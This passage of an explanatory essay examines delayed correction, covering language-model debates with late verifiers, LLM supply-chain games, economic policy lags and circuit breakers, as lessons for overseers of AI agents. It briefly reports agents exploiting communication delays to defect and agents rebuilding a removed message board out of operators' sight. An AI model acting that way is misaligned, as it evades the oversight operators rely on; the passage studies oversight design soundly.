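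In ordinary fact-checking, by contrast, a verifier that has looked up the answer would say that the value is 100, and an agent already at 100 would stay there however old the check was. A late check could still do harm, for example if the verifier wrote "your estimate is too high" about an estimate that the agent had since lowered. Whether the equation applies would depend on how often real verifiers phrase corrections relative to an old answer, and how strongly agents respond when they do. Neither could be measured in this set-up because the program fixed both the direction and the size of the correction.

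According to the June version, the error reached 17 on the same scale in the bare equation but stayed within about 1 in the debates. The models evidently didn't follow even imposed corrections exactly when they were very large, which would lower the effective gain as the swings grow.

These results come from only eight questions and need to be replicated, preferably by someone else. Itkin also wrote the May simulation of delayed punishment, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

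### Four hundred factual questions

The June version also contained experiments on ordinary factual questions. In one, three agents debated 30 questions that their model tended to get wrong, against a majority that insisted on a false answer. About 80 per cent of the debates reached the correct answer with a verifier of moderate strength, about 40 per cent when the verifier made agents adopt its correction in full, and none when a critic without evidence replaced the verifier. In another set of debates, swings in the error did not grow with the delay, and the June version concluded that factual verification is stable whatever the delay.

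The June version gave a reason for this. The distance between an answer and the truth can't be negative, so the error can't overshoot zero, and the oscillation should stop there. That holds only if nothing adds new error. If faulty agents add 20 points of error every round and a verifier removes 80 per cent of the error from two rounds earlier, an error that starts at zero climbs to 64, falls back to zero, stays near zero for about three rounds while the verifier responds to old errors, and then climbs again. The cycle repeats about every nine rounds. Itkin now accepts that the boundary at zero doesn't rule out oscillation when new error keeps being added. The September version also calls the old factual comparisons inconclusive because they used small selected samples, departed from the planned controls, and labelled identical delays as different.

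A larger study replaces the earlier experiments. It runs each of 400 new questions twice, once with no delay and once with a delay of five rounds, for 800 runs. Itkin fixed the questions and conditions in advance and kept every request and response, which some of the earlier experiments had not done. Each answer is scored as right or wrong, and the study measures how much the error in a run moves between those two values.

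The longer delay may have increased or reduced these swings. Many agents declined to answer in some rounds, and an abstention is neither right nor wrong. If an agent alternates between correct answers and abstentions, its score swings every round when abstentions count as wrong and never changes when they count as right. Itkin computed the widest range of results that such scoring choices allow, and it includes both increases and decreases. A few answers also remained hard to score after a review of their meaning, but abstentions account for most of the range's width.

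This finding is much weaker than "delay has no effect", and it shouldn't reassure people who deploy verifiers. It also doesn't support the oscillation theory. In a later analysis of the data, agents abstained less often at the longer delay on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fewer abstentions do not mean more correct answers, and the estimated change in the variability of the scored errors was compatible with zero. The study does expose a gap in the mathematical model, though. The model treats a belief as a single number, so it can't represent "I don't know" or describe an agent that responds to a late correction by abstaining.

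### Swings in other loops of language models

Supply chains can test how language models behave when they choose the size of the correction themselves. A company orders stock to correct a shortage, but the goods arrive later. If it forgets what it has already ordered, it orders again and ends up with too much. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) put a separate agent in charge of each of four companies in a chain, from a retailer to a supplier. Orders normally arrived three periods after the agent placed them, and customers bought about 12 units per period, give or take 3.

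Agents from all three models tested turned these small changes into large ones. On average, orders at the supplier's end swung about 4 to 13 times as much as customer demand. A simple program that ordered exactly what its own customer had just ordered produced almost no amplification, except at the supplier during a simulated fire. The program faced the same delay but never tried to correct its stock level, so the delay could not cause mistimed corrections.

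Delay does not explain all of the agents' swings. Agents from two of the models ordered nothing in 39 to 60 per cent of their decisions and then placed large orders, even though small orders carried no extra cost. This habit alone produces swings. Amar did not vary the delay, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. But earlier work does point to the delay mechanism. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents, like human players, don't fully count the orders already on their way. An overseer with the same weakness would tighten a limit again because its last tightening had not yet shown up in the count.

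In the simulations of *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical agents amplified orders even when demand was idealised and visible to them. Their orders varied much less than those of people in comparable studies, so language models may manage a delayed system more steadily than humans do, at least in this game.

A single run is poor evidence of how delay affects these systems. Amar repeated one set of games with the same model, instructions and customer demand. In one game, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of demand in the first run and 134 times in the second. Failed calls to the model had distorted earlier games because the software recorded them as decisions to order nothing. No calls failed in either of these runs, so the difference came from the model's randomness, which the supply chain amplified. An experiment that compared two delays with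 one run each could easily have found an effect in either direction.

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) finds that tiny changes to the input can lead committees of language models to different decisions, even when the software runs deterministically. This can happen without a late overseer, so large differences between runs are evidence of a delay effect only if they grow with the delay.

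Oscillation also occurs when corrections are up to date. In *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026), a language model checked and revised its own answers to 440 reasoning tasks, up to three times each. When the model was simply asked to reconsider, it changed its answer and then changed it back in 14.5 per cent of tasks. The rate was 3.6 per cent with a system that diagnosed the type of error, stopped when revisions no longer helped, and returned to an earlier version if a revision made the answer worse. Without the stopping rule, the system's rate was 10.3 per cent.

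A linear loop with current information flips back and forth indefinitely only if each correction is twice the size of the error. Here, the model more likely had two candidate answers and abandoned whichever one it was told to doubt. The experiment also couldn't have detected the slower cycles that delay produces, because its loops ended after three revisions and even a one-round delay gives a cycle of about six rounds at the stability limit.

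One experiment, *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), varied the delay between language models but had no overseer. Two agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or take advantage of the other. As messages took longer to arrive, agents from several models began to exploit the slow response, although nobody had told them to. The rule-breakers in the May simulation also have a motive to exploit delay, but Itkin's debating agents do not, so the belief model may understate the harm from delay.

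## What monetary and fiscal policy show about late correction

Experiments with AI agents are still few and short, but governments have spent decades trying to steady national economies with late information. Central banks run monetary policy through interest rates and the money supply, while fiscal policy works through taxes and public spending. Either can take effect so late that it feeds a boom or deepens a slump, and economists have argued since at least the 1950s about how often that happens.

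### When a correction reduces variance

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman, a leading critic of active policy, reduced the question to a sum in an essay called *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*. National income at any moment is the income there would have been without the policy, plus whatever the policy adds or takes away. Its variance follows the standard rule for a sum:

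variance with policy = variance without policy + variance of the policy's effects + 2 × their covariance.

Any policy that affects income adds variance of its own through the middle term. It steadies income only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh that variance, so it has to push income down mostly when income would otherwise be high, and up mostly when it would be low. As Bordo and Schwartz (1983) put it in *The Importance of Stable Money*, the action has to match the disturbance in both timing and size.

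The best size follows from the sum. Let s be the standard deviation of the policy's effects, divided by the standard deviation of income without policy, and let r be the correlation between the two. The variance that remains, as a share of the variance without policy, is then

1 + s² + 2rs.

The amplification ratio is the square root of this. Policy reduces the variance if s is smaller than −2r. The reduction is greatest at half that limit, s = −r, where a fraction 1 − r² of the original variance remains.

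If a policy's effects have a correlation of −0.5 with the income swings they are meant to remove, the best policy is half as large as those swings and cuts the variance by a quarter. A policy as large as the swings leaves the variance unchanged, and a still larger one increases it. A correlation of −0.5 doesn't imply incompetence, because if income and the policy's effects both follow bell curves, such a policy pushes in the right direction two-thirds of the time. A policy that is right only half the time adds variance at any size.

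The same calculation applies to the marketplace. Suppose that without correction, violations would vary around 200 an hour with a standard deviation of 30, and that the correlation is again −0.5. Corrections with a standard deviation of 15 reduce the standard deviation of violations to 26. Corrections with a standard deviation of 30 leave it at 30, and those with a standard deviation of 45 raise it to 40.

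The correlation between a regular cycle and a correction that mirrors it depends only on how late the correction arrives. If the correction is late by a fraction f of a cycle, the correlation is −cos(2πf).

| Correction is late by | Correlation | Best size | Variance left at best size | Variance left at full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/12 of a cycle | −0.87 | 87% | 25% | 27% |
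| 1/8 | −0.71 | 71% | 50% | 59% |
| 1/6 | −0.50 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 0 | none | 100% | 200% |
| 1/2 | +1 | none | 100% | 400% |

A full-size correction, one as large as the swing itself, does harm once it is more than a sixth of a cycle late. Beyond a quarter of a cycle, a correction of any size does harm, because it pushes the wrong way more than half the time. (After three-quarters of a cycle it would start to fall into step with the next swing, but real cycles are too irregular for anyone to rely on that.)

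*What Ends Recessions?* (Romer and Romer, 1994) dates the low points of eight US recessions between 1954 and 1991, which lets us convert these fractions to months. The low points were about five years and three months apart on average, with gaps ranging from just over two years to nine and a half. A sixth of the average gap is ten and a half months and a quarter is about sixteen months, so it matters whether monetary policy takes nine months or eighteen to work.

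Friedman's calculation leaves out feedback because it takes the policy's effects as given and compares them with uncorrected income. A real policymaker observes only corrected income, so reacts partly to the results of earlier corrections. The formula still holds, but the size of the policy's effects and their correlation with uncorrected income no longer vary separately, because a higher gain changes both. Feedback can also make the harm greater. The overseer with a six-hour delay and a gain of 1/6 per hour nearly doubled a disturbance that repeated every 36 hours, although six hours is only a sixth of that cycle. A full-size correction in Friedman's calculation can at worst double a swing, but in a linear loop beyond its critical delay, swings can grow without limit.

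### The lag before a decision and the lag after it

Friedman expected the lags of monetary policy to be long and variable, and Bordo and Schwartz describe the two parts he had in mind. The *inside lag* is the time between a disturbance and the authority's response, and the *outside lag* is the time between that response and its effect on the economy. For an overseer of AI agents, measurement and decision make up the inside lag, while enforcement and the agents' response make up the outside lag.

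Central banks can have a short inside lag. Romer and Romer read the records of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to find out when its officials noticed each of the eight recessions. Officials noticed within three months of the peak in output in all but two, those of 1960 and 1990, and in both cases they had already begun to lower interest rates because growth looked slow. But they did not always lower rates when they expected a downturn. In early 1974 they expected output to fall, yet they raised rates that spring because they were worried about inflation. They did not acknowledge until October that the decline would last.

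Fiscal policy usually needs a vote, but most of the delay in the 1975 tax cut came before anyone proposed it. Output peaked in the last quarter of 1973, and the government at first did nothing. It proposed the tax cut in January 1975, Congress passed it in March, and the first rebates went out in May, after the economy had passed its low point.

In *The Lag in Effect of Monetary Policy* (1961), Friedman argued that discretion makes this worse because inertia and politics make it hard to reverse a deliberate policy that has turned out wrong, so its errors last longer than those of an automatic response.

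The outside lag is harder to measure. *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (Havránek and Rusnák, 2012) collected 198 estimates from 67 published studies of 30 countries. Each estimate is the time from a rise in interest rates to when prices are furthest below where they would otherwise have been. Adjusted for weaknesses in some of the studies, the average was 29 months, with a standard deviation of 19 months.

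The average is less reliable than it looks, because in 98 of the 198 estimates prices were still falling when the researchers' projections ended, usually after five years. For those estimates, Havránek and Rusnák had to use the length of the projection as the lag, and the average was 49 months. The other 100, in which prices reached a low point and then levelled off or recovered, averaged 18 months.

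The measure also overstates how long a central bank has to wait for results. Prices keep falling relative to their normal path as long as inflation is below normal, so the gap is largest only when the effect on inflation ends. A bank that targets inflation should therefore see an effect well before 29 months.

The average lag was 42 months in the United States and 15 in the Czech Republic. Financial development best explained the differences between countries, and Havránek and Rusnák suggest that financial institutions in large rich economies have more ways to protect themselves against surprise decisions by the central bank.

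Aruoba and Drechsel (2024), in *The Long and Variable Lags of Monetary Policy*, looked at separate categories of US consumer prices. Overall prices fell by a statistically significant amount only after more than three years. Some categories responded much sooner than others, and some prices rose at first, so a single figure for the lag hides a wide spread. (A spread-out response is usually easier to stabilise than a fixed wait of the same average length.)

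Output responds sooner than prices. Gordon (1978), in *What Can Stabilization Policy Achieve?*, found that recessions began an average of 8.5 months after the month of tightest money, with a range of six to ten months over four episodes. In Romer and Romer's main regression, most of the effect on output comes between the second and fifth quarters after a rate change. Monetary policy therefore has no single lag, and an official who has to look perhaps a year ahead to steady output may have to look three times as far to bring down the price level.

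The strength of the effect can also change. The Federal Reserve raised rates quickly in 2022, and the economy was slow to react. Barrett and Platzer (2026), in *Has the Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy Changed Since 2022?*, used a model fitted to earlier data to work out what size of policy shocks would explain what happened next. They conclude that policy had about 75 per cent of its usual effect from February to July 2022. In the delay equations, this is a loss of gain, not a longer delay, but an official waiting for inflation to fall can't easily tell the two apart. Raising rates further is the right response if the effect is weak, but it causes overshoot if the effect is merely late.

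### Eight American recessions

Once the Federal Reserve acted, it acted strongly. Its main interest rate fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points between the peak in output and the quarter after output reached its low point. Over the same period, deliberate changes in taxes and spending moved the federal budget towards deficit by only about 0.7 per cent of GDP.

Romer and Romer estimated how much each kind of policy contributed to growth in the year after the low point. They used two regressions of their own and a commercial forecasting model. The second regression is meant to isolate changes in interest rates that were not responses to the economic outlook. Growth in that year averaged 4.6 per cent. The table shows each policy's contribution in percentage points.

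| Policy | First regression | Second regression | Forecasting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary policy after the peak in output | +1.6 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Monetary policy before the peak | −0.9 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| Deliberate fiscal action after the peak | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Automatic fiscal changes after the peak | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.9 |

Lower interest rates clearly come out as the main policy behind recoveries. The second row is more relevant to late correction. Rate rises from before the downturn were still holding back growth after the economy had shrunk and begun to recover, so the later cuts partly served to cancel the earlier rises.

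Without any policy changes, growth in that year would probably have been about average, so the economy would have stopped shrinking but would not have made up the lost output quickly. The smallest delay equation, which has no self-correction, rests on a similar assumption.

All this depends on the assumed lag. When Romer and Romer tried a Federal Reserve model in which rate changes act much more slowly, rate cuts contributed little to the first year of recovery, which came mostly from forces other than policy. The causes of recovery are also open to dispute. In a comment printed with Romer and Romer's paper, John Cochrane recalls an old objection to Friedman's historical evidence, that models in which money has no effect on output could produce the same pattern. If the central bank always cuts rates when output falls, and output usually recovers, a recovery will follow the cuts whether or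 not they caused it.

Deliberate fiscal action was small because presidents mostly used measures that needed little or no approval from Congress, such as speeding up planned spending. Congress cut taxes in response to a recession only twice. One of those cuts took effect quickly, in January 1954, because the law already provided for it and President Eisenhower only had to let it happen. In the two estimates where deliberate fiscal action has a noticeable effect, the recovery of 1975 accounts for more than half of that effect.

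The larger fiscal measures tended to come when the economy was already growing. President Nixon proposed a big package of tax cuts in August 1971, more than a year after the recession ended. Monetary policy was also loose. The main interest rate fell from 7.9 to 3.9 per cent in the three quarters after the recession and reached its low of 3.5 per cent in early 1972, although inflation was not falling.

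Romer and Romer consider policy too expansionary in 1967–68, 1972 and 1986–87. Averaged over those five years, their regressions show that policy added 1.7 and 2.6 percentage points a year to growth that was already above normal, although the forecasting model shows no net contribution. They argue that the stimulus led to the inflation that later forced the Federal Reserve to tighten.

That sequence resembles the overshoot in the marketplace, but delay is not the only possible cause. Romer and Romer attribute the mistakes to officials who worried too much about weak growth or were too optimistic about inflation. Those officials may have pursued the wrong target even with up-to-date figures.

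Over the whole period, the first regression suggests that active policy made recessions worse. With constant real interest rates and a constant budget stance, the recessions of 1960 and 1969 would not have happened, and output would have fallen half as much in the recessions of 1973 and 1981. However, the Federal Reserve was also trying to bring inflation down, which may have required slow growth at some point. By the same estimate, policy prevented a long and severe recession in the early 1990s.

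### Taxes and benefits that adjust by themselves

Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits that respond to the economy without a new decision, so their inside lag is close to zero. When people lose their jobs, they pay less income tax and claim unemployment benefit, which supports their spending before any official has noticed a recession. When they find work again, the support stops without a vote.

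These changes were 1.6 per cent of GDP in the eight recessions, more than twice as large as the deliberate ones. They also contributed more to growth in two of Romer and Romer's three estimates. The exception is the second regression, whose fiscal results Romer and Romer give little weight because they are so imprecise.

*Fifteen Years of Aggressive Discretionary Fiscal Policy* (Hall, 2023), a Mercatus Center study, compares US fiscal policy with the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustain. From 1965 to 2021, the effect of automatic stabilisers on the budget had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap. For deliberate policy over the latest 15 years, the correlation was 0.55, although this policy provided almost four times as much stimulus. Much of this stimulus continued after the economy had begun to overheat in 2022, which left the Federal Reserve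 to reverse it.

Friedman's formula suggests how much such a difference in timing could matter. A policy whose effects had a correlation of −0.98 with income could remove up to 96 per cent of the variance, while one with −0.55 could remove at most 30 per cent. These are only illustrations, because Hall's figures compare the budget with an economy that policy has already influenced, while the formula requires the policy's effect on income and what income would have been without it. The 0.98 figure is also partly built in, because the Congressional Budget Office, whose figures Hall uses, calculates the automatic changes from an estimate of how GDP affects the budget.

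In the delay equations, this kind of stabiliser acts like agents' self-correction, so slower corrections can be delayed longer without destabilising the system. But its size is limited, which is why governments still use deliberate policy in deep recessions. Gordon favoured more automatic devices for fiscal policy because debates in Congress delay tax changes until the wrong stage of the business cycle. One example was a Swedish fund that let companies avoid tax on profits if they moved investment from booms to recessions.

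### Modigliani's defence of active policy

Instead of active policy, Friedman proposed a law that would make the money supply grow at a steady, known rate. Franco Modigliani replied in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, which appears with a debate between the two men in *The Monetarist Controversy* (Modigliani and Friedman, 1977). He accepted that policy can destabilise an economy and thought the warning had usefully limited economists' ambitions, but he denied that policy had destabilised the US economy after the war.

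His first argument came from a simulation he ran with Lucas Papademos. They used a large model of the US economy to rerun the years from 1959 to mid-1971 with the money supply growing at a steady 3 per cent a year. The simulated economy was stable when they removed the major outside shocks, but with the actual shocks left in, it was 50 per cent less stable than the real economy had been.

The result depends on the model, which Modigliani had helped to build. In that model, an economy with a fixed money supply takes about three years to absorb a demand shock. Steady money growth would look better in a model where the economy recovered faster. Bordo and Schwartz describe the wider evidence from such simulations as mixed. Most studies of the period up to the mid-1960s found that actual policy did better than a fixed rule. But Friedman himself estimated that a rule would have done better between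 the two world wars, and a later study of nine industrial countries found that a rule would have made growth much steadier from the late 1960s to the late 1970s.

Modigliani also looked for periods when the money supply had grown steadily. He found two, 1953–57 and 1971–74, and output was less stable in both than in the years between. Two periods are weak evidence, especially since the second included a severe rise in oil prices, but they count against the idea that unsteady money growth was the main source of unsteady output.

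The argument most relevant to oversight is that slow-growing errors leave time for correction. Friedman had warned that a government aiming at the wrong unemployment rate would cause ever-rising inflation. Modigliani answered that inflation moves at "a crawl not a gallop". The US economy was overheated from 1965 to mid-1970, yet inflation rose only from about 1.5 to 5.5 per cent, so officials had years to notice and correct the mistake. In his view most people did notice, but politics stopped them from acting. Gordon makes a similar point about deep recessions. Even the boldest stimulus proposals in 1975 would have closed only part of the gap in the first year of a two- or three-year recovery, which left time to adjust if the stimulus proved too strong.

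### When people see the correction coming

People also change their behaviour when they expect a policy, which can change its effect. Robert Lucas pointed out that the measured effect of a policy depends on the policies people were used to at the time, and may not hold under a new one. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. For example, after a decade of inflation, American workers demanded contracts that tied wages to prices, and wages then responded differently to the next rise in prices.

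People's expectations can even reverse a policy's effect. According to Gordon, textbooks taught that more money means lower interest rates in the short run. Once traders knew that the Federal Reserve was aiming for a particular rate of money growth, they took a high weekly money supply figure as a sign that it would soon tighten policy, and interest rates went up. Expectations can also undermine fiscal policy. If Congress spends months debating a cut in sales tax, shoppers have a reason to wait for it, and spending falls just when the cut was meant to raise it. A temporary rise in income tax may do little because people expect it to end, and spending hardly slowed after the US government imposed one in 1968.

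Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace took the idea furthest. In their model only surprises affect output, so a policy rule that people fully understand has no effect on it. Gordon replies that such an economy would hardly need policy, because it would correct itself quickly. But actual economies went through long slumps in 1976–78 even though inflation was fairly steady and predictable.

Central banks have also learned to shorten the outside lag by shaping expectations through *forward guidance*, public statements about where interest rates are likely to go. *Two thoughts on the transmission of monetary policy* (Waller, 2026), a speech by a member of the Federal Reserve's governing board, gives a recent example. In September 2021 the Federal Reserve signalled that it would tighten. It did not raise rates until March 2022, but by mid-February the interest rate on two-year government bonds had already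 risen by nearly two percentage points. Waller estimates that this took about six months off the usual lag of 12 to 24 months.

Guidance can also lengthen the inside lag. In September 2020 the Federal Reserve promised to keep rates near zero until employment and inflation met certain conditions. Inflation rose quickly during 2021, and Waller says the promise "unnecessarily delayed rate increases".

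Waller also argues that large shocks shorten lags. People ignore small changes in the economy but pay attention to big ones, and when firms review their prices more often, they pass on a change in policy sooner. This is plausible, but a shorter lag doesn't mean a larger total effect. Barrett and Platzer suggest that policy had less effect than usual in early 2022 because prices were more responsive. A model fitted to small, ordinary rate changes may therefore be wrong about both the delay and the gain of a large one.

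### From economies to AI agents

Friedman's condition also applies to AI agents because it is purely arithmetic. An overseer whose corrections are often mistimed should make them smaller, even if each one looks reasonable when it is made. The economic record also gives a reason to plan the end of a correction in advance. The Federal Reserve noticed most recessions quickly, but much of the later trouble came from stimulus that went on too long. In the marketplace, a tight limit that expires unless someone renews it would be safer in this respect than one that stays until someone lifts it.

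The marketplace could also use an automatic stabiliser by holding a deposit on every offer and keeping it if the order turned out to be fake. Total penalties would then rise and fall with the number of violations, without anyone having to count them or set a new limit. The remaining delay would be the half-hour it takes to discover a fake order. As with taxes, the size of the deposit would be limited, because large deposits would also drive away honest traders.

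A central bank can notice a recession within months, but then has to wait a year or more for its decision to work. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, nearly all the delay came before the company noticed the problem. An operator in that position has much to gain from better monitoring and little from forward guidance.

Lessons about anticipation are harder to apply to AI agents. Workers and traders had years to learn how the Federal Reserve behaves, whereas a language-model agent may have no memory of past enforcement. It might still respond to the announcement of a limit by hurrying to post its fake orders before the limit takes effect. If so, an operator who had measured how agents respond to surprise limits would misjudge the effect of announced ones.

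The economic evidence is also limited in ways that evidence about AI agents need not be. Romer and Romer studied eight recessions over about forty years, each with its own causes, and the central bank was fighting inflation at the same time. Economists can rerun 1974 with a different interest rate only in a model, but an operator can run the same marketplace hundreds of times, with and without the overseer, and vary only the delay.

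Even with a lag of 29 months, a correction could have arrived in time to matter in the late 1960s, because inflation built up over about five years. On OpenAI's second message board, by contrast, dozens of agents had joined within hours, and the company took 11 days to notice. A central banker can often wait to see what the last rate rise did before deciding on another. That approach would suit an overseer of agents whose behaviour drifts over months, but it would work poorly during an outbreak.

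## Thresholds, hard stops and gradual responses

Many automated overseers have only two settings, unlike central banks, which usually move interest rates in steps. A platform suspends an account or leaves it alone, and a spending cap blocks a purchase or lets it through. On-off rules like these are easy to write, explain and audit, but with any delay they produce swings that never die out.

### Why an on-off rule keeps oscillating

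Suppose the marketplace overseer turns enforcement on when violations are above 200 and off when they are below. Violations rise by 10 an hour while enforcement is off and fall by 30 an hour while it is on. Each switch takes effect two hours after violations cross 200.

After violations rise past 200, they keep rising for two hours and reach 220. Enforcement then brings them back to 200 in 40 minutes, but it stays on for another two hours and lowers them to 140. Violations then take six hours to climb back to 200, completing a cycle of about 10.7 hours.

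In general, if violations rise at a rate u, fall at a rate v and the delay is T, they peak uT above the threshold and bottom out vT below it. Adding up the four parts of the cycle gives its length:

T + uT/v + T + vT/u = T × (u + v)² / (uv).

Under an on-off rule, the size of the swings and the length of each cycle are proportional to the delay, so a shorter delay makes the swings smaller and more frequent but never removes them. They persist because the overseer enforces as hard at a count of 201 as at 300, even though 201 is much closer to the target. A proportional rule eases its correction as the count nears the target, so it settles if the delay is below a critical value.

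Engineers call this relay feedback. *Relay self-oscillations for second order, stable, nonminimum phase plants* (2018) defines a loop as self-oscillating if every starting point leads to the same limit cycle, as happens here.

The cycle is easy to miss in summary figures. Enforcement is on for u/(u + v) of the time, which is a quarter here, regardless of the delay. The average count is 180, so a manager looking only at daily averages would conclude that the overseer is doing slightly better than its target.

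### Changing the size and frequency of the swings

An operator can weaken the response, set a separate threshold for releasing enforcement, or limit how fast enforcement can change. The table shows each of these changes separately. In the last three rows, enforcement takes four hours to rise from zero to full strength, four hours to fall back to zero, or four hours in each direction.

| Rule | Peak above 200 | Trough below 200 | Length of cycle |
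|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 60 | 10.7 hours |
| Violations fall by 15 an hour, not 30 | 20 | 30 | 8.3 hours |
| Release only at a count of 160 | 20 | 100 | 16 hours |
| Slow tightening and slow release | 25 | 102 | 20.9 hours |
| Slow tightening only | 25 | 57 | 12.9 hours |
| Slow release only | 20 | 105 | 18.7 hours |

A weaker response halves the depth of the trough but doesn't change the peak, which depends only on how fast violations rise during the delay. It also can't control as fast a rise. The original enforcement removes 40 violations an hour, which turns a rise of 10 an hour into a fall of 30. The weaker version removes 25, so if violations rose by 30 an hour without enforcement, they would keep increasing with it.

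A separate release threshold is mainly useful against noise, though it also makes the swings larger and less frequent. If violations occur independently, an hourly count of 200 varies by about 14 by chance, so enforcement would keep switching on and off when the count is near a single threshold. A gap of 40 between the two thresholds prevents most of this. The delay widens the effective gap. *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018) reports that a controller for a machine with a loose gear coupling was set to switch at speeds of 0.1 radians per second in either direction but actually switched at 0.2, which produced a steady cycle.

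The rate limit adds a lag of its own, and limiting both tightening and release makes the swing about 60 per cent larger. Nearly all of the increase comes from the slow release, which keeps violations falling long after they have passed the target. Slow tightening adds little to the swing here and reduces the effect of false alarms. An hour of mistaken enforcement removes 40 violations under the original rule but only about 10 if enforcement has to build up and fade at the limited rate.

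None of these changes ends the cycle, but a graded response can. Suppose enforcement starts at a count of 175 and rises steadily to full strength at 275. At 200 it removes exactly the 10 violations an hour that would otherwise appear, so the marketplace can settle there. Within this band the overseer follows a proportional rule with a gain of 40/100, or 0.4 per hour. Gain times delay is 0.8, well below the limit of π/2. The band could be narrowed to about 51 violations before the swings returned.

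The graded rule is slower in a crisis. At a count of 240, it removes 26 violations an hour, compared with 40 under the on-off rule. The level at which the count settles also shifts when conditions change. If violations rose by 20 an hour instead of 10, the count would settle at 225. Still, the result agrees with Itkin's simulation, in which learning agents went out of control much less often under gentle enforcement than under sharp.

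### A halt that waits for a diagnosis

The on-off rule lifts enforcement as soon as the violation count looks acceptable, whereas a latched halt stays in place until someone has found the cause and decided to lift it. Because falling violations don't loosen a latched halt, the feedback loop is open and can't oscillate.

Aviation uses both kinds of reset, depending on how dangerous it is to lose a system. Code7700's *Circuit Breakers*, a page for pilots, quotes the Boeing 777 manual on tripped electrical breakers. In flight, the crew may reset a breaker once, after about two minutes of cooling, if the captain judges that losing the system seriously affects safety. On the ground, the crew should reset it only after maintenance staff have found it safe.

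Hard stops interrupt service even when the alarm is false. The overseer that counted violations for an hour before raising an alarm gave a false one about every four months. If each alarm shut the marketplace for a two-day investigation, honest traders would lose about six days of trading a year to false alarms.

A halt also causes problems when the system restarts. If the cause of the violations is still there, they begin to rise again at the old rate, much as OpenAI's agents had a new message board within days of losing the first. Work also piles up during a halt. A thousand agents that have each postponed a few offers may post them all in the first minute after the restart, and the overseer then has to judge a surge caused by its own halt.

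### What happened when exchanges stopped trading

Stock and futures exchanges, where much of the trading is automated, halt trading after sharp price moves. On 6 May 2010 the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. The trigger was a program selling 75,000 contracts. It aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when other programs traded more.

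In the last step down, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange operator CME Group. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the contract gained 6.4 per cent over 23 minutes. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders enter new orders. The exchange has an interest in that account, but the timing of the selling supports it. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original selling program kept running until 2.51 pm, six minutes into the recovery, so the market did not recover simply because the selling stopped.

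The pause covered only the futures. While the futures recovered, many individual shares and funds kept falling, and in 20 minutes more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their starting levels. We also can't tell from one successful pause what would have happened without it.

US regulators responded with trading pauses for individual shares. If a price leaves a band around its average over the last five minutes, trading in that share stops for five minutes. This rule produced 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says that 1,058 of them fell on 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. The other 80 per cent of such products had none. Those that were halted averaged more than three halts each, the pattern of a rule that switches on and off repeatedly.

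Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* traces the halts to a spike in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of traders willing to take the other side, so the halts did not start the trouble. When funds reopened, one exchange limited how far their prices could move. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, these limits slowed the rebound and caused further volatility and delays. They also left many orders unfilled, although reopening prices were less scattered than on other exchanges. This looks like the slow release in the table, which prolongs a correction after it is no longer needed.

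Market-wide halts have a mixed record. In October 1997 the US market stopped for 30 minutes after falling about 4.5 per cent. Twenty-four minutes after reopening, it hit the second trigger, at about 7 per cent, and closed for the day. Regulators concluded that the triggers were too low. China used much of the same design in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5 per cent and closure for the day at 7. According to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2016), the second closure came half an hour into trading on 7 January, and the regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. A spokesman quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets* denied that it was the main reason for the slump but said that it had done more harm than good. Wang, Kim and colleagues also conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide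 circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to its volatility.

The best evidence that pauses can help comes from Tokyo's stock market. Exchanges halt trading when prices are already volatile, so simply comparing volatility with and without halts makes halts look harmful. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, avoided this problem by using a Tokyo rule that sets the trigger in yen rather than as a percentage. One share may therefore pause after a move of 1.5 per cent and another only after 3 per cent, for reasons that have little to do with how they trade. Across about 873,000 opening sessions of individual shares, a pause reduced volatility in the next half hour by about 31 per cent, whereas the simple comparison had shown an increase.

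The Tokyo rule is closer to a gradual response than to a hard stop. Traders can keep entering orders during a pause, and the exchange widens the permitted price range every three minutes until buyers and sellers agree. On 13 March 2020 Toyota's shares were due to open at 5,850 yen, far below the previous close of 6,309. They opened nine minutes late, after the third widening, at 5,926. On average, about 14 per cent of the initial move had reversed by the time trading began, mainly because traders entered new orders against it.

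An earlier study of Nasdaq by Hautsch and Horvath found the opposite, with more volatility after five-minute pauses. Kasahara and Yamada can't say whether the conflicting results come from differences in methods or rules. Their estimates also show weaker benefits after price falls and in turbulent markets, when exchanges most want pauses to work.

### The rush before an expected halt

A halt can affect behaviour before it happens. Shareholders who expect trading to stop may sell early to avoid being unable to sell while bad news arrives. Their selling pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt, which gives other shareholders more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

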